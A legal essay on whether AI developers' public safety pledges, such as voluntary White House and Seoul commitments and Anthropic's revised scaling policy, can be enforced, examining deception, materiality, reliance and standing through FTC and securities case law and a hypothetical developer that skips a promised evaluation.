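# Who Can Enforce an AI Company's Safety Promise to the Public: Materiality, Reliance, Loss and Standing

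## What AI companies have promised, and what a legal claim needs

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised the public that they will test models for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft, and hold back any model whose risks they cannot control. These promises mostly concern catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, used that term in the first version of its safety policy to mean large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

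A statement of this sort is a public promise. It concerns a company's future conduct or present safeguards, and the company makes it to the public at large rather than to a particular buyer or investor. Such promises fit awkwardly into the law of the United States, where plaintiffs have brought the suits so far. American law on deception developed around sales, loans and share dealings, and it protects people who acted on a false statement in a transaction. If a company breaks a public promise but nobody has yet been harmed, it is far from clear who can sue.

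Private plaintiffs suing over a broken safety promise must usually show a loss and often reliance, meaning that they acted, or held back from acting, because of the statement. Public enforcers usually need to show neither. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, and state attorneys general can ordinarily proceed against a deception, which in consumer law means a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material to them. They can ordinarily do so even if nobody was actually misled.

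### The promises

The first large set of promises dates from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The signatories promised, among other things, to have internal and external testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to report publicly what their systems can do and where they fail. They intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

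Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. The text of the eight commitments contained no test for whether a company had done enough (in one passage the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams"), so the researchers first had to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero on the security of model weights. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, because apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish such evidence. Anyone who sued over these commitments would struggle to show what counts as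 breaking one, even before having to prove reliance or loss.

The commitments companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to break. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, lists sixteen signatories, including Samsung, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai and the large American developers. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so how definite its promise is depends on the framework it publishes.

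Anthropic had already made a promise of this kind on its own, in the Responsible Scaling Policy it adopted in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, says that perhaps the most notable part of its policy is a commitment to pause scaling or delay releasing new models whenever the company's ability to build them outpaces its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. The pledge was still in the policy in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) begins by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptably low.

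Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026 in a complete rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new policy lists what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do and, separately, the more ambitious measures the whole industry ought to take. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry list unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a company might find it impossible to put the strictest safeguards in place alone.

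Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make a good case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has yet to match them. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this is not a promise to pause. The new text does contain firm commitments to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it has followed its own main procedures. Separate documents cover Anthropic's legal duties, including those under SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI transparency law, which forbids certain false statements about catastrophic risk.

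The latest joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump. They agreed to internal controls on their models, a team inside each company to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The signatories wrote of developing the technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

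According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". That is right as far as it goes: nobody can ask a court to make a signatory appoint an auditor merely because the accord mentions one. It does not follow that a signatory could safely announce an audit that never took place, and there is an argument that the FTC can already enforce voluntary commitments as statements to consumers. (The day after the signing, ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported, from one unnamed source, that the agency had opened a broad probe into the safety of AI systems.)

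Companies also make promises in passing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote as Anthropic's chief executive that he believed it possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". An outsider could hardly tell whether the company had broken this promise, because it depends on what the company's leaders believe. The same essay makes a promise that is easier to check. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on future ones, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei also announced that the company had put off training its next model from November to January, which Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes as a delay of at least six weeks. That delay does not oblige the company to delay again.

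### Which broken promises deceive anyone

In a hypothetical case, a developer states on its website that it will not run any model above a certain capability level until an outside evaluator has approved the safeguards. It then builds and runs such a model without consulting an evaluator, and tells nobody. No accident follows, and the omission becomes known a year later.

Suppose the developer had also written that year, in a description of the model, that the evaluator had approved it. That would be a false statement of present fact, which is the clearest kind of deception.

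Suppose instead that the developer wrote only the pledge, but never meant to use an evaluator. Courts treat this as a false statement of fact too, because a person who makes a promise also asserts that they intend to keep it. Lord Justice Bowen, an English judge, remarked in 1885 that a person's state of mind is a fact. Insincerity is hard to prove, since breaking a promise does not by itself show that the promisor never meant to keep it. A plaintiff needs other evidence, such as internal messages or a launch schedule that never left time for the evaluation.

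A developer that meant its pledge when it posted it but broke it later, perhaps under deadline pressure, did not deceive anybody at the time of posting. If it had made the promise in a contract, the other party could sue for breach, but a statement on a website is not ordinarily a contract. In a mild example from October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It published these shortfalls itself and judged that they posed minimal risk, so it is hard to find a deception in its conduct.

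But a sincere promise can become a false statement if the company leaves it published after it stops keeping it. In the invented case, the pledge is still on the website on the day the developer runs the model. Somebody who reads it that day will probably take it as a description of how the developer now works, which is false. Much depends on the wording, since "we will" refers to the future and "we do not run" to the present. Still, I expect a claim over a secretly abandoned pledge to rest on the pledge having become false more often than on proof that the company was lying from the beginning.

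The case would be different if the developer had openly withdrawn the pledge before running the model, because nobody who read the announcement would have had a false belief about what it was doing. Anthropic's change of February 2026 looks like an open withdrawal, since the company published the new text with its reasons and had warned in the first version that the framework would evolve. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders nonetheless regard the change as a broken commitment. They may be right as a matter of trust, but a claim of deception would need evidence that Anthropic did not mean the pledge while it stood, or had stopped following it before saying so.

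### What a plaintiff has to show

Even if a company has deceived the public, a private plaintiff must prove several other things. One is materiality, which means that the statement was important enough to affect the decision of the person the law protects. In consumer law that person is someone choosing a product, and in securities law it is someone deciding whether to buy or sell an investment. A statement may therefore matter a great deal to the world without being material in the legal sense.

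Puffery is a boast too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable person to act on, and it cannot support a legal claim. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says it expects "to lead the industry in practices that reduce the risks from AI", which is probably close to puffery. The pledge in the invented case is too specific to be puffery because it states a capability level and provides for an outside evaluator.

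To prove reliance, a plaintiff typically shows that she saw or heard the statement and would have acted differently without it. In some settings, courts presume reliance and the defendant must disprove it. Loss is the harm that followed. Anger at being deceived is seldom enough by itself, and the plaintiff nearly always has to show that she lost money or property, for example by paying too high a price or owning shares that fell in value.

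Standing is a plaintiff's right to bring a claim in a given court. In federal court, the plaintiff must show an injury in fact, which is a harm that is concrete, particular, and actual or imminent. The plaintiff must also trace that harm to the defendant and show that the court could remedy it. State courts set their own rules, and some are looser. A judge who finds no standing dismisses the case without deciding whether the company lied.

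Scienter is knowledge that a statement is false, or recklessness about whether it is. Fraud claims generally require it, while many consumer protection laws do not. It can be hard to establish in a large company, because engineers who skipped a promised evaluation may never have seen the promise on the company's website, and the staff who maintain the website may not know about the evaluation.

Courts have long required that somebody relied on the false statement. In *Pasley v Freeman* (1789), an English court let merchants sue a man who had falsely vouched for a customer's credit. They had no contract with him, but their connection to him was that they had sold goods because of his lie. Reliance shows causation, because without it the plaintiff might have suffered the same loss had the defendant kept quiet. It also limits who may sue, which matters when a false statement can reach millions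 of readers.

The law leaves it to the state to act on wrongs done to everyone. Courts have long treated a blocked public road in a similar way. The authorities can act against whoever blocked it, but a private person can claim damages only for harm beyond the inconvenience that all road users share. A secretly broken promise about catastrophic risk is much like the blocked road, because the added danger falls on more or less everyone and, until an accident happens, hardly anyone has a separate injury.

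### The people who might complain

Eight people learn that the developer in the invented case skipped the approval. Their dealings with it differ, and so do their complaints.

| Person | Dealings with the developer | Likely complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscriber who read the pledge | Pays a monthly fee, and chose this product partly because of the pledge | Paid for a more careful developer than the real one |
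| Subscriber who did not read it | Pays the same fee for the same product | Paid a price that the pledge may have helped to support |
| Private investor | Bought shares directly from the developer before it listed | Bought into a business with a hidden risk |
| Stock-exchange shareholder | Bought listed shares from a stranger | The share price fell when the news came out |
| Donor | Gave money to the developer's charitable arm for safe AI | The gift supported something else |
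| Employee | Turned down another job because of the pledge | Took the job on a false footing |
| Rival | Paid for outside approval of its own models | Lost time and customers to a developer that cheated |
| Bystander | None | Lived for a year with a risk that the developer claimed to control |

Several of them have real counterparts. Amodei wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers. The stock-exchange shareholder is more recent. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, as Scripps News reported, so public investors can now buy and sell them based on the company's statements about safety.

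## Materiality: whose decision the promise must affect

A court deciding whether the developer's pledge was material will consider only what the truth would have meant to a consumer or an investor. It will ignore the bystander in the invented case, who lived with the extra risk for a year, got nothing in return, and may have the best reason of anyone to be angry.

### The consumer's choice

Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a claim is material if it is "likely to affect a consumer's choice of or conduct regarding a product". The agency does not have to find a customer who changed her mind, and the test covers more than the decision to buy. The FTC cites its complaint against Volkswagen over wrong instructions for installing an oil filter, which affected people who already owned the car. Similarly, an AI company's safety promise would be material if it were likely to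 affect whether subscribers cancel or stop giving a chatbot confidential documents.

The FTC takes consumers' preferences as given and does not examine whether one product is objectively better than another. A real difference between two products is therefore immaterial if it is unlikely to affect anyone's choice. A user who would leave a developer for skipping a promised outside evaluation counts toward materiality, even if the evaluator would have found nothing wrong. But if users are indifferent to evaluations, the promise is immaterial even if the evaluation would have prevented a disaster.

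The FTC often needs no evidence of what consumers want, because it presumes that some claims are material. It presumes this of every express claim, on the theory that a business would not promote something unless it believed customers were interested. It presumes the same of claims that the seller meant to imply, claims that the seller knew or should have known were false, and claims that significantly involve health, safety or other matters that would concern a reasonable consumer. In *Novartis v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court listed these presumptions and upheld the FTC's finding that a claim in advertisements for Doan's back-pain pills was material.

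Both presumptions fit the pledge in the invented case less well than they first appear to, even though it is both an express claim and a claim about safety. The presumption for express claims depends on the company having spoken in order to sell something. But a developer may publish a safety pledge to persuade legislators not to regulate it, or to recruit researchers who worry about AI. Its decision to publish is then weak evidence of what its customers want.

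The FTC's example of a safety claim comes from a case against Firestone over its tyres, and a tyre that fails endangers the driver who bought it. A catastrophic AI accident would threaten a chatbot subscriber no more than a neighbour who has never used one. The FTC could still rely on its broader wording about other matters of concern to consumers, but it would then have to explain why a reasonable consumer is concerned about such an accident when choosing a chatbot.

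A developer may also rebut a presumption with its own evidence. The FTC would then have to show that consumers care about the claimed feature, which it says it can do with a reliable survey, credible testimony, or evidence that the product with the feature sells for more. In a case about the painkiller Anacin, it reasoned that if people paid much more for Anacin than for plain aspirin, they probably valued the special ingredient that the advertisements implied it had. Chatbots would be hard to compare this way because they differ in so much besides their developers' safety practices.

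Some critics think the FTC already relies too heavily on its presumptions. Nomi Technologies, which tracked shoppers' phones inside stores, promised in its privacy policy that people could opt out in the stores, but they could not. The FTC brought a deception case against the company. ICLE (2017), a research centre for law and economics, argued that the case had in effect abolished the materiality requirement. If the FTC treated AI pledges as it treated Nomi's policy, it could easily find them material. But Nomi settled in 2015, so no court ruled on whether the FTC's approach was right.

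In the FTC's view, a material deception is also likely to injure consumers. If they would have chosen differently without the deception, they have ended up with something they did not want, and the FTC regards that as the injury. It calls injury and materiality "different names for the same concept". The FTC therefore need not wait for a broken pledge to cause an accident. But if subscribers would have stayed anyway, the deception did not injure them in this sense, however much danger the developer added.

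The same reasoning helps the rival in the table. According to the FTC, deception injures honest competitors as well as consumers because it diverts customers who would have preferred the competitor's product. A rival that paid for real evaluations has therefore lost something if customers stayed with the deceptive company because of its pledge, but not if they stayed because its chatbot was better at writing code.

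### The investor's decision

The test for investors comes from a takeover dispute. National Industries had bought 34% of another company, TSC, and put five of its nominees on TSC's board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of all of TSC's assets to National. Northway, one of the shareholders, sued because the document recommending the deal left out facts about how far National already controlled TSC and how good the terms were.

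A lower court had held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this standard as too low because companies afraid of liability would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact need not have changed her vote, but it must have carried real weight in her thinking. Courts often ask whether the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available to her.

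In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court applied this test to the buying and selling of shares. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied that it was discussing a merger when it was. Nobody could be sure that the merger would happen, so the Court told judges to balance the probability of such an event against its magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity". (The decision is better known for its presumption that investors relied on the misstatement.)

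An unlikely event can therefore be material if its effect on the company is big enough. A catastrophic risk may not meet this test, because its effect on the company can be very different from its effect on the world.

A hypothetical example shows how much more outsiders can lose than shareholders. A developer worth $50 billion skips a promised evaluation, which adds a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model causes an accident that kills 100,000 people. At $10 million per life, the accident would cost outsiders $1 trillion, so their expected loss is $1 billion. Shareholders are not liable for the company's debts, so they can lose only what their shares are worth. If the accident bankrupts the developer, they lose $50 billion, so their expected loss is $50 million.

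| What might happen | Added chance | Expected loss to outsiders | Expected loss to shareholders | Loss per $100 of shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accident kills 100,000 people and bankrupts the developer | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $50 million | $0.10 |
| Accident kills 1 million people and bankrupts the developer | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $50 million | $0.10 |
| News of the skipped evaluation drives customers away, and the developer loses a tenth of its value | 1 in 5 | None | $1 billion | $2.00 |

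An accident that killed ten times as many people would cost the shareholders no more, because the smaller accident would already bankrupt the developer. On these numbers, they should worry twenty times more about a scandal than about the catastrophe. Deaths among outsiders matter to this calculation only if they reduce the company's value, for example through lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers.

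The result would be different if skipping the evaluation added a 1 in 20 chance of bankruptcy. The expected loss would then be 5% of the company's value, which few investors would call trivial. A developer that has warned the public about the dangers of its own technology may find it awkward to argue in court that the added chance was negligible. Judges do not apply this calculation mechanically, and neither *TSC* nor *Basic* sets a percentage at which a loss becomes material.

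A diversified shareholder could object to measuring magnitude by the company alone. A pension fund may own shares in thousands of companies, and a catastrophe that killed a million people would damage most of them, so the fund has a financial reason to care about harm to outsiders. I doubt that this would persuade many courts, because the wording of *Basic* refers to the activity of the company that made the statement. The argument might be more persuasive where the decision is a vote, as it was in *TSC*, because a shareholder who would never sell over a skipped evaluation might well vote against the directors who allowed it.

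### A distant risk at trial

New York's attorney general tested an argument about a distant risk by suing Exxon Mobil under the Martin Act, New York's securities law, and a related statute on repeated fraud. Neither statute required the state to prove that Exxon knew its statements were false or that any investor had relied on them. The state lost after a twelve-day trial with eighteen witnesses. In *People v Exxon Mobil Corp* (2019), the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, found no misstatement that would have mattered to a reasonable investor.

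Exxon had published two reports in March 2014 on how it managed the risks of climate change. It wrote that it allowed for future climate policies by assuming a cost of carbon, which would reach about $80 a ton in developed countries by 2040. When it evaluated individual projects, it used separate figures for the cost of emissions. According to the state, the reports led the public to believe that the two sets of figures were the same.

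Justice Barry Ostrager found that Exxon had distinguished them, so materiality was not the state's only problem. He also held that the difference would not have mattered to a reasonable investor. The state had no evidence that the reports moved the market or that analysts took notice of them, and Exxon's internal assumptions did not affect its financial statements. He wrote that no reasonable investor would base a decision on "speculative assumptions of costs that may be incurred 20+ or 30+ years" later, on projects that Exxon had not identified.

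This last point is open to doubt, since Exxon wrote the reports because investors had asked for them. Ceres, a group of institutional investors with nearly $3 trillion in assets, had written to the company about climate risk, and shareholders withdrew two formal proposals in exchange for the reports. These investors plainly cared about the subject, but they may not have cared about the particular figures in dispute. The state's own first witness, who worked for one of the investors, said she had been interested in Exxon's "big-picture approach".

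The judge may also have made a legal mistake. According to a filing in a separate federal appeal, posted online by the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2020), he wrongly treated buying and selling as the only investment decisions that count. If that is right, a misleading report could be material because it affected how shareholders voted or whether they pressed the company to change. This would help a shareholder complaining about a broken AI pledge, because it can be hard to show that a safety policy moved the share price.

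The pledge in the invented case avoids some of the problems in Exxon. It concerns a model that the developer is running now, not costs in 2040. A promise to obtain an evaluator's approval also comes close to being specific enough to guarantee "some concrete fact or outcome", as Ostrager required. But if the share price did not move when the developer published the pledge or when the breach became public, a judge who followed Ostrager would probably find that investors did not care.

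### Whether the pledge is about the product

In a consumer case, the developer's best argument is that catastrophic risk is not a feature of the product it sells. A subscriber pays for answers, drafts and code. She gets the same output whether or not an evaluator approved the model, and if the model causes a disaster, she will be no worse off than people who never subscribed.

Buyers often care about how a company behaves as well as what it sells. People pay more for coffee grown by farmers who received a fair price, although it tastes no different. The FTC can treat such concerns as material, since its 1983 statement quotes a standard legal text on the "more-or-less sentimental considerations" that ordinary people regard as important. Subscribers also have a practical reason to care about the pledge. They cannot inspect the model or check what happens to their data, so they may take a developer's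 care over catastrophic risk as a sign that it is careful about everything else.

I find the reply convincing as a description of some buyers, but it does not help much under a statute that requires a close link to a sale. New York City sued Exxon, Shell and BP over advertisements promoting their work on wind, solar power and biofuels. The consumer law it sued under covers only statements "made in connection with the sale" of consumer goods or services. The City argued that the campaign as a whole made the companies look greener than they were and so encouraged people to buy their petrol.

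In *The City of New York vs. Exxon Mobil Corp. et al* (2025), the New York Supreme Court dismissed the case. The advertisements did not mention petrol, and the City had not alleged that the companies sold any of the cleaner products mentioned in them. The judge reasoned that if the City were right, the law would cover any statement about a company's brand. The appeal court affirmed the dismissal on 8 October 2026, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *City of New York v. Exxon Mobil Corp*. The judges were deciding how far the City's law reached, not whether the advertisements were material, but a developer could make the same argument about a safety pledge that never mentions its chatbot.

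The result might depend on where the developer used the dangerous model. If it ran the model only in its own laboratories, the pledge was as unrelated to the chatbot on sale as the wind farms were to the petrol. If subscribers were using the model themselves, the pledge described the product they were paying for, and the New York decision would probably help the developer much less.

The City also complained that advertisements for particular brands of petrol did not mention climate change. That claim failed partly because the City had alleged that consumers already knew fossil fuels cause climate change, so the companies' silence could hardly have misled them. A developer's similar argument that everybody has heard of the dangers of AI would be weaker, because general awareness of a risk does not tell anyone whether a particular safeguard exists. Until the breach came out, only the developer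 knew that it had skipped the evaluation.

Other places have broader laws, as the New York judge acknowledged. In Massachusetts, where the statute covers trade "directly or indirectly affecting the people" of the state, a similar claim against Exxon survived a motion to dismiss. So did one in Vermont, where the law does not require the deception to have occurred in a specific consumer transaction. In Washington, D.C., an appeal court let an environmental group proceed with its case against Coca-Cola over the company's statements about sustainability. All three courts decided only whether the cases could go ahead. Even so, the same broken pledge might support a claim in Massachusetts but not in New York City.

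The federal statute is also relatively broad. The FTC (2016) quotes it as forbidding deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce", but confined the policy statement containing that quotation to commercial speech. A pledge on a page that sells subscriptions is more clearly commercial than one in a chief executive's essay about AI policy.

Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”* argued that the FTC could enforce the 2023 White House commitments, since it can act on a broken promise made to consumers in a blog post or at a public forum. The law firm pointed out that the FTC had often sued companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy schemes. The comparison is useful but weakest on materiality, which the firm did not discuss. It is easy to see why users would care about a privacy scheme that protects their own data, whereas most of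 the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to other people.

### Whether users care

Attorneys general who are suing OpenAI argue that a reputation for safety increased the use of ChatGPT. Events in early 2026 also suggest that users respond to a developer's conduct. On Friday 27 February, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not loosen its safeguards to allow the military to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. By Saturday, Claude was the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

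Users turned against ChatGPT at the same time. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, found that American users deleted the app 295% more often that Saturday than on the day before. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of the app in Apple's App Store grew by 775%. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude that week.

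Many of these people evidently switched products because of what the companies had done, not because either chatbot had improved. The FTC's test covers this kind of conduct, which is hard to reconcile with the view that consumers care only about features. But few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so even a 295% rise in deletions may amount to a small share of ChatGPT's users. Claude was also climbing before the dispute. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* reports that it ranked 42nd in Apple's store until Anthropic ran advertisements during the Super Bowl, and that it stayed in the top ten afterward. 9to5Mac described its time at the top as brief.

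A bigger problem with using this episode to show that a pledge about catastrophic risk is material is that the dispute was about surveillance and weapons. It was front-page news and involved an unpopular demand from the government, so users could form an opinion without reading a safety policy. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development on 24 February, three days before it lost the contract, so that promise was not what brought a million people a day to Claude that week. Those users may not have heard that it was gone, or may not have minded.

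A survey could separate these explanations. Researchers would offer people the same chatbot at the same price and tell only some of them that the developer had skipped a promised evaluation. If the people who were told were noticeably less likely to choose it, the FTC would have the kind of evidence it asks for. The choice of participants would matter because the FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by its effect on a reasonable member of that group. A hospital choosing a system for its doctors may care far more about an outside evaluation than a student who wants help with an essay would.

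## Reliance: who acted because of the promise

A survey could show that a safety pledge matters to reasonable customers, but not that any particular customer acted on it. In most private suits over a false statement, the plaintiff has to prove that she acted on the statement. Proving this is easiest for a subscriber who read the pledge or an employee who turned down another job because of it. Courts have relaxed the requirement for investors and for consumers who sue as a group, some of whom never saw the statement.

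### Whom the speaker must answer to

American courts often take their fraud rules from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of case law. Under section 531, someone who makes a fraudulent statement is liable to the people he "intends or has reason to expect" to act, or refrain from acting, because of it. He is liable only for the money they lose by justifiably relying on the statement in the kind of transaction he meant or had reason to expect it to influence. Section 533 extends liability to people who hear the statement second-hand, if he intended or had reason to expect that it would reach them and influence such a transaction.

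A plaintiff therefore does not need to have visited the developer's website. If the developer describes its pledge to a journalist whose readers buy software for hospitals, a hospital that acts on the article may have a claim. But according to the Restatement's commentary, the speaker must have information pointing to an "especial likelihood" that the statement will reach a group of people and influence them. The possibility that anybody might read it on the internet is not enough. A developer has good reason to expect its pledge to reach and influence business customers choosing a supplier, but little reason to expect this of a couple deciding whether to buy a house near its data centre.

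Holding back from acting counts as reliance, though it is harder to prove. In *Small v. Fritz Companies* (2003), the California Supreme Court let shareholders sue for fraud under state law if reading false financial reports had led them to keep their shares. (Federal securities law gives a claim only to people who bought or sold.) Because anyone can claim afterwards that she would have sold, the court wanted shareholders to specify how many shares they would have sold and when. It also wanted evidence of conduct, as opposed to "unspoken and unrecorded thoughts". A subscriber who says she would have cancelled will face the same suspicion. It might help if she had once emailed a colleague that the firm should stay with this developer because outsiders check its models.

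Reliance must also be justifiable. A person may rely on a statement of intention if she has reason to believe that the speaker will carry it out. If a developer publishes its pledge with a warning that the policy may change at any time, it can argue that nobody was entitled to rely on the pledge. That argument is much weaker if the developer changed its practices but left the old text on its website.

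### Enforcing the pledge as a promise

Promissory estoppel can help a plaintiff even if the developer meant to keep its pledge when making it. Under section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a court can enforce a promise that was never part of a bargain if the promisor should reasonably have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. The court may limit the remedy, for example by ordering the developer to repay what the plaintiff spent instead of ordering it to hire an evaluator.

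But the plaintiff must first show that there was a promise, which the same Restatement defines as a commitment to whoever the promisor is addressing. A promisor can address everybody. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the seller of a supposed influenza remedy advertised £100 for anyone who used it as directed and still fell ill. Lord Justice Bowen and his colleagues rejected the company's argument that nobody can contract with the whole world, holding that it had made an offer to the whole world and a contract with those who did what the advertisement asked.

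The advertisement specified what readers had to do and what they would get for it. The pledge in the invented case requires nothing of its readers and offers none of them anything in particular, so it looks more like a policy announcement. American judges have been reluctant to enforce such announcements. Passengers sued Northwest Airlines for giving their records to NASA despite a privacy statement on its website. In 2004 a federal court in Minnesota dismissed their contract claim because broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts. The judge added that the passengers had not alleged that they read the statement.

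A large customer can write the pledge into its own agreement with the developer and then sue for breach of contract without proving that the promise influenced it. A subscriber paying a monthly fee lacks the bargaining power to negotiate such a term.

### Shareholders who never read it

The plaintiffs in *Basic* had sold their shares while the company was denying the merger talks. If each plaintiff had to prove she had read the denials, the case could not have gone ahead as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The Supreme Court accepted a presumption of reliance known as fraud on the market. In an efficient market, a share's price reflects the company's public statements, including its lies, so anyone who trades at that price relies on the lies indirectly. The company can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that a plaintiff would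 have traded anyway.

The stock-exchange shareholder in the invented case could sue on this basis without having heard of the pledge. In *Halliburton II* (2014), the Supreme Court kept the presumption but allowed companies to defeat it before a judge certifies the class, which lets the group sue together. To do so, a company must prove that the statement did not affect the price.

A statement can keep a share price from falling even if the price doesn't rise when the statement is made. Suppose investors already assume an outside evaluator approves the developer's models, and the shares trade at $100. The developer posts its pledge, and the price stays at $100. If disclosing the truth would have lowered the price to $98, the pledge has kept it $2 too high.

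Investors used this theory against Goldman Sachs. The bank had told them that "our clients' interests always come first" and that it had extensive procedures for dealing with conflicts of interest. In April 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Goldman of selling clients an investment without telling them that a hedge fund betting against it had helped design it. Goldman's shares fell sharply. In *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), the Supreme Court told judges to consider how generic a statement is when deciding whether it affected the share price. Specific bad news is less likely to have corrected a vague statement. In 2023 a federal appeals court found too little connection between Goldman's general assurances and the detailed accusations, and ordered the trial judge to decertify the class.

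A developer that had said only that it takes safety seriously could probably defeat a class in the same way. The pledge in the invented case more closely matches the news that the developer ran a model above the stated level without approval, which contradicts the pledge point by point. The developer could still argue that the shares fell because investors feared new regulation, or that the press had reported the breach months earlier and the price had not moved. Goldman made a similar argument, pointing to 36 earlier dates on which news about its conflicts had not moved its share price.

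None of this helps the private investor, who bought directly from the developer before it listed. Her price came from a negotiation, or from a funding round in which a few large investors set the terms. It did not reflect informed traders' response to the developer's public statements, so she cannot claim to have relied on those statements by relying on the price. She has to prove that she knew of the pledge and invested because of it. That may not be hard for a venture fund that asked about safety before it invested and kept the answers, but it is much harder for someone who bought a small stake through an intermediary.

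Such an investor might turn to another presumption, from *Affiliated Ute Citizens v. United States* (1972). The Supreme Court there excused plaintiffs from proving reliance where the fraud consisted mainly of silence about something the defendant had a duty to disclose, since nobody can prove that she relied on words she never heard. The investor could argue that the developer failed to disclose the skipped evaluation. But almost any false statement also leaves out the truth, and courts are wary of letting plaintiffs relabel one as an omission. In 2021 a federal appeals court refused to apply the presumption to a pension fund that had bought Volkswagen bonds in a private offering, because the fund's claims over cheating on emissions tests rested largely on things the company had said.

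After a developer's shares begin trading, as Anthropic's did in November 2026, people who buy on the exchange can invoke *Basic* if they show that the market is efficient. (Buyers who complain of a false statement in the registration document for the offering usually need not prove reliance at all.)

### Consumers who never read it

California's Unfair Competition Law, or UCL, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Since voters amended it in 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property "as a result of" the practice. In *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), smokers accused cigarette companies of lying for decades about addiction and disease. The companies argued that every smoker in the class had to meet the new requirement. The California Supreme Court held, four to three, that only the named plaintiffs, who represent the class, had to.

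Those plaintiffs had to show that they relied on the lies, but the lies didn't have to be the only reason they smoked. They also didn't have to identify particular advertisements, because the campaign was so long. A court may also infer that plaintiffs relied on a statement if it was material.

The subscriber who read the pledge could therefore represent the one who did not. It is less certain that the class could include every subscriber, because *Tobacco II* concerned advertising that was very hard to avoid. In *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), a federal appeals court would not presume that everyone who bought certain Acura cars had seen Honda's much smaller campaign for a braking system. A pledge that appears when people sign up for a chatbot would support a broad class, unlike one on page 14 of a safety policy, which few subscribers will have seen.

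### The donor: Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it money, then later sued it for abandoning the purpose for which he said he gave it. The disputed promise concerned OpenAI's structure, not its safeguards, although the founders had agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement". According to Piedmont Exedra's *Judge's ruling gives Musk green light to press forward*, Musk claimed that, to get his contributions, the defendants had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found at an early stage that he had adequately alleged fraud.

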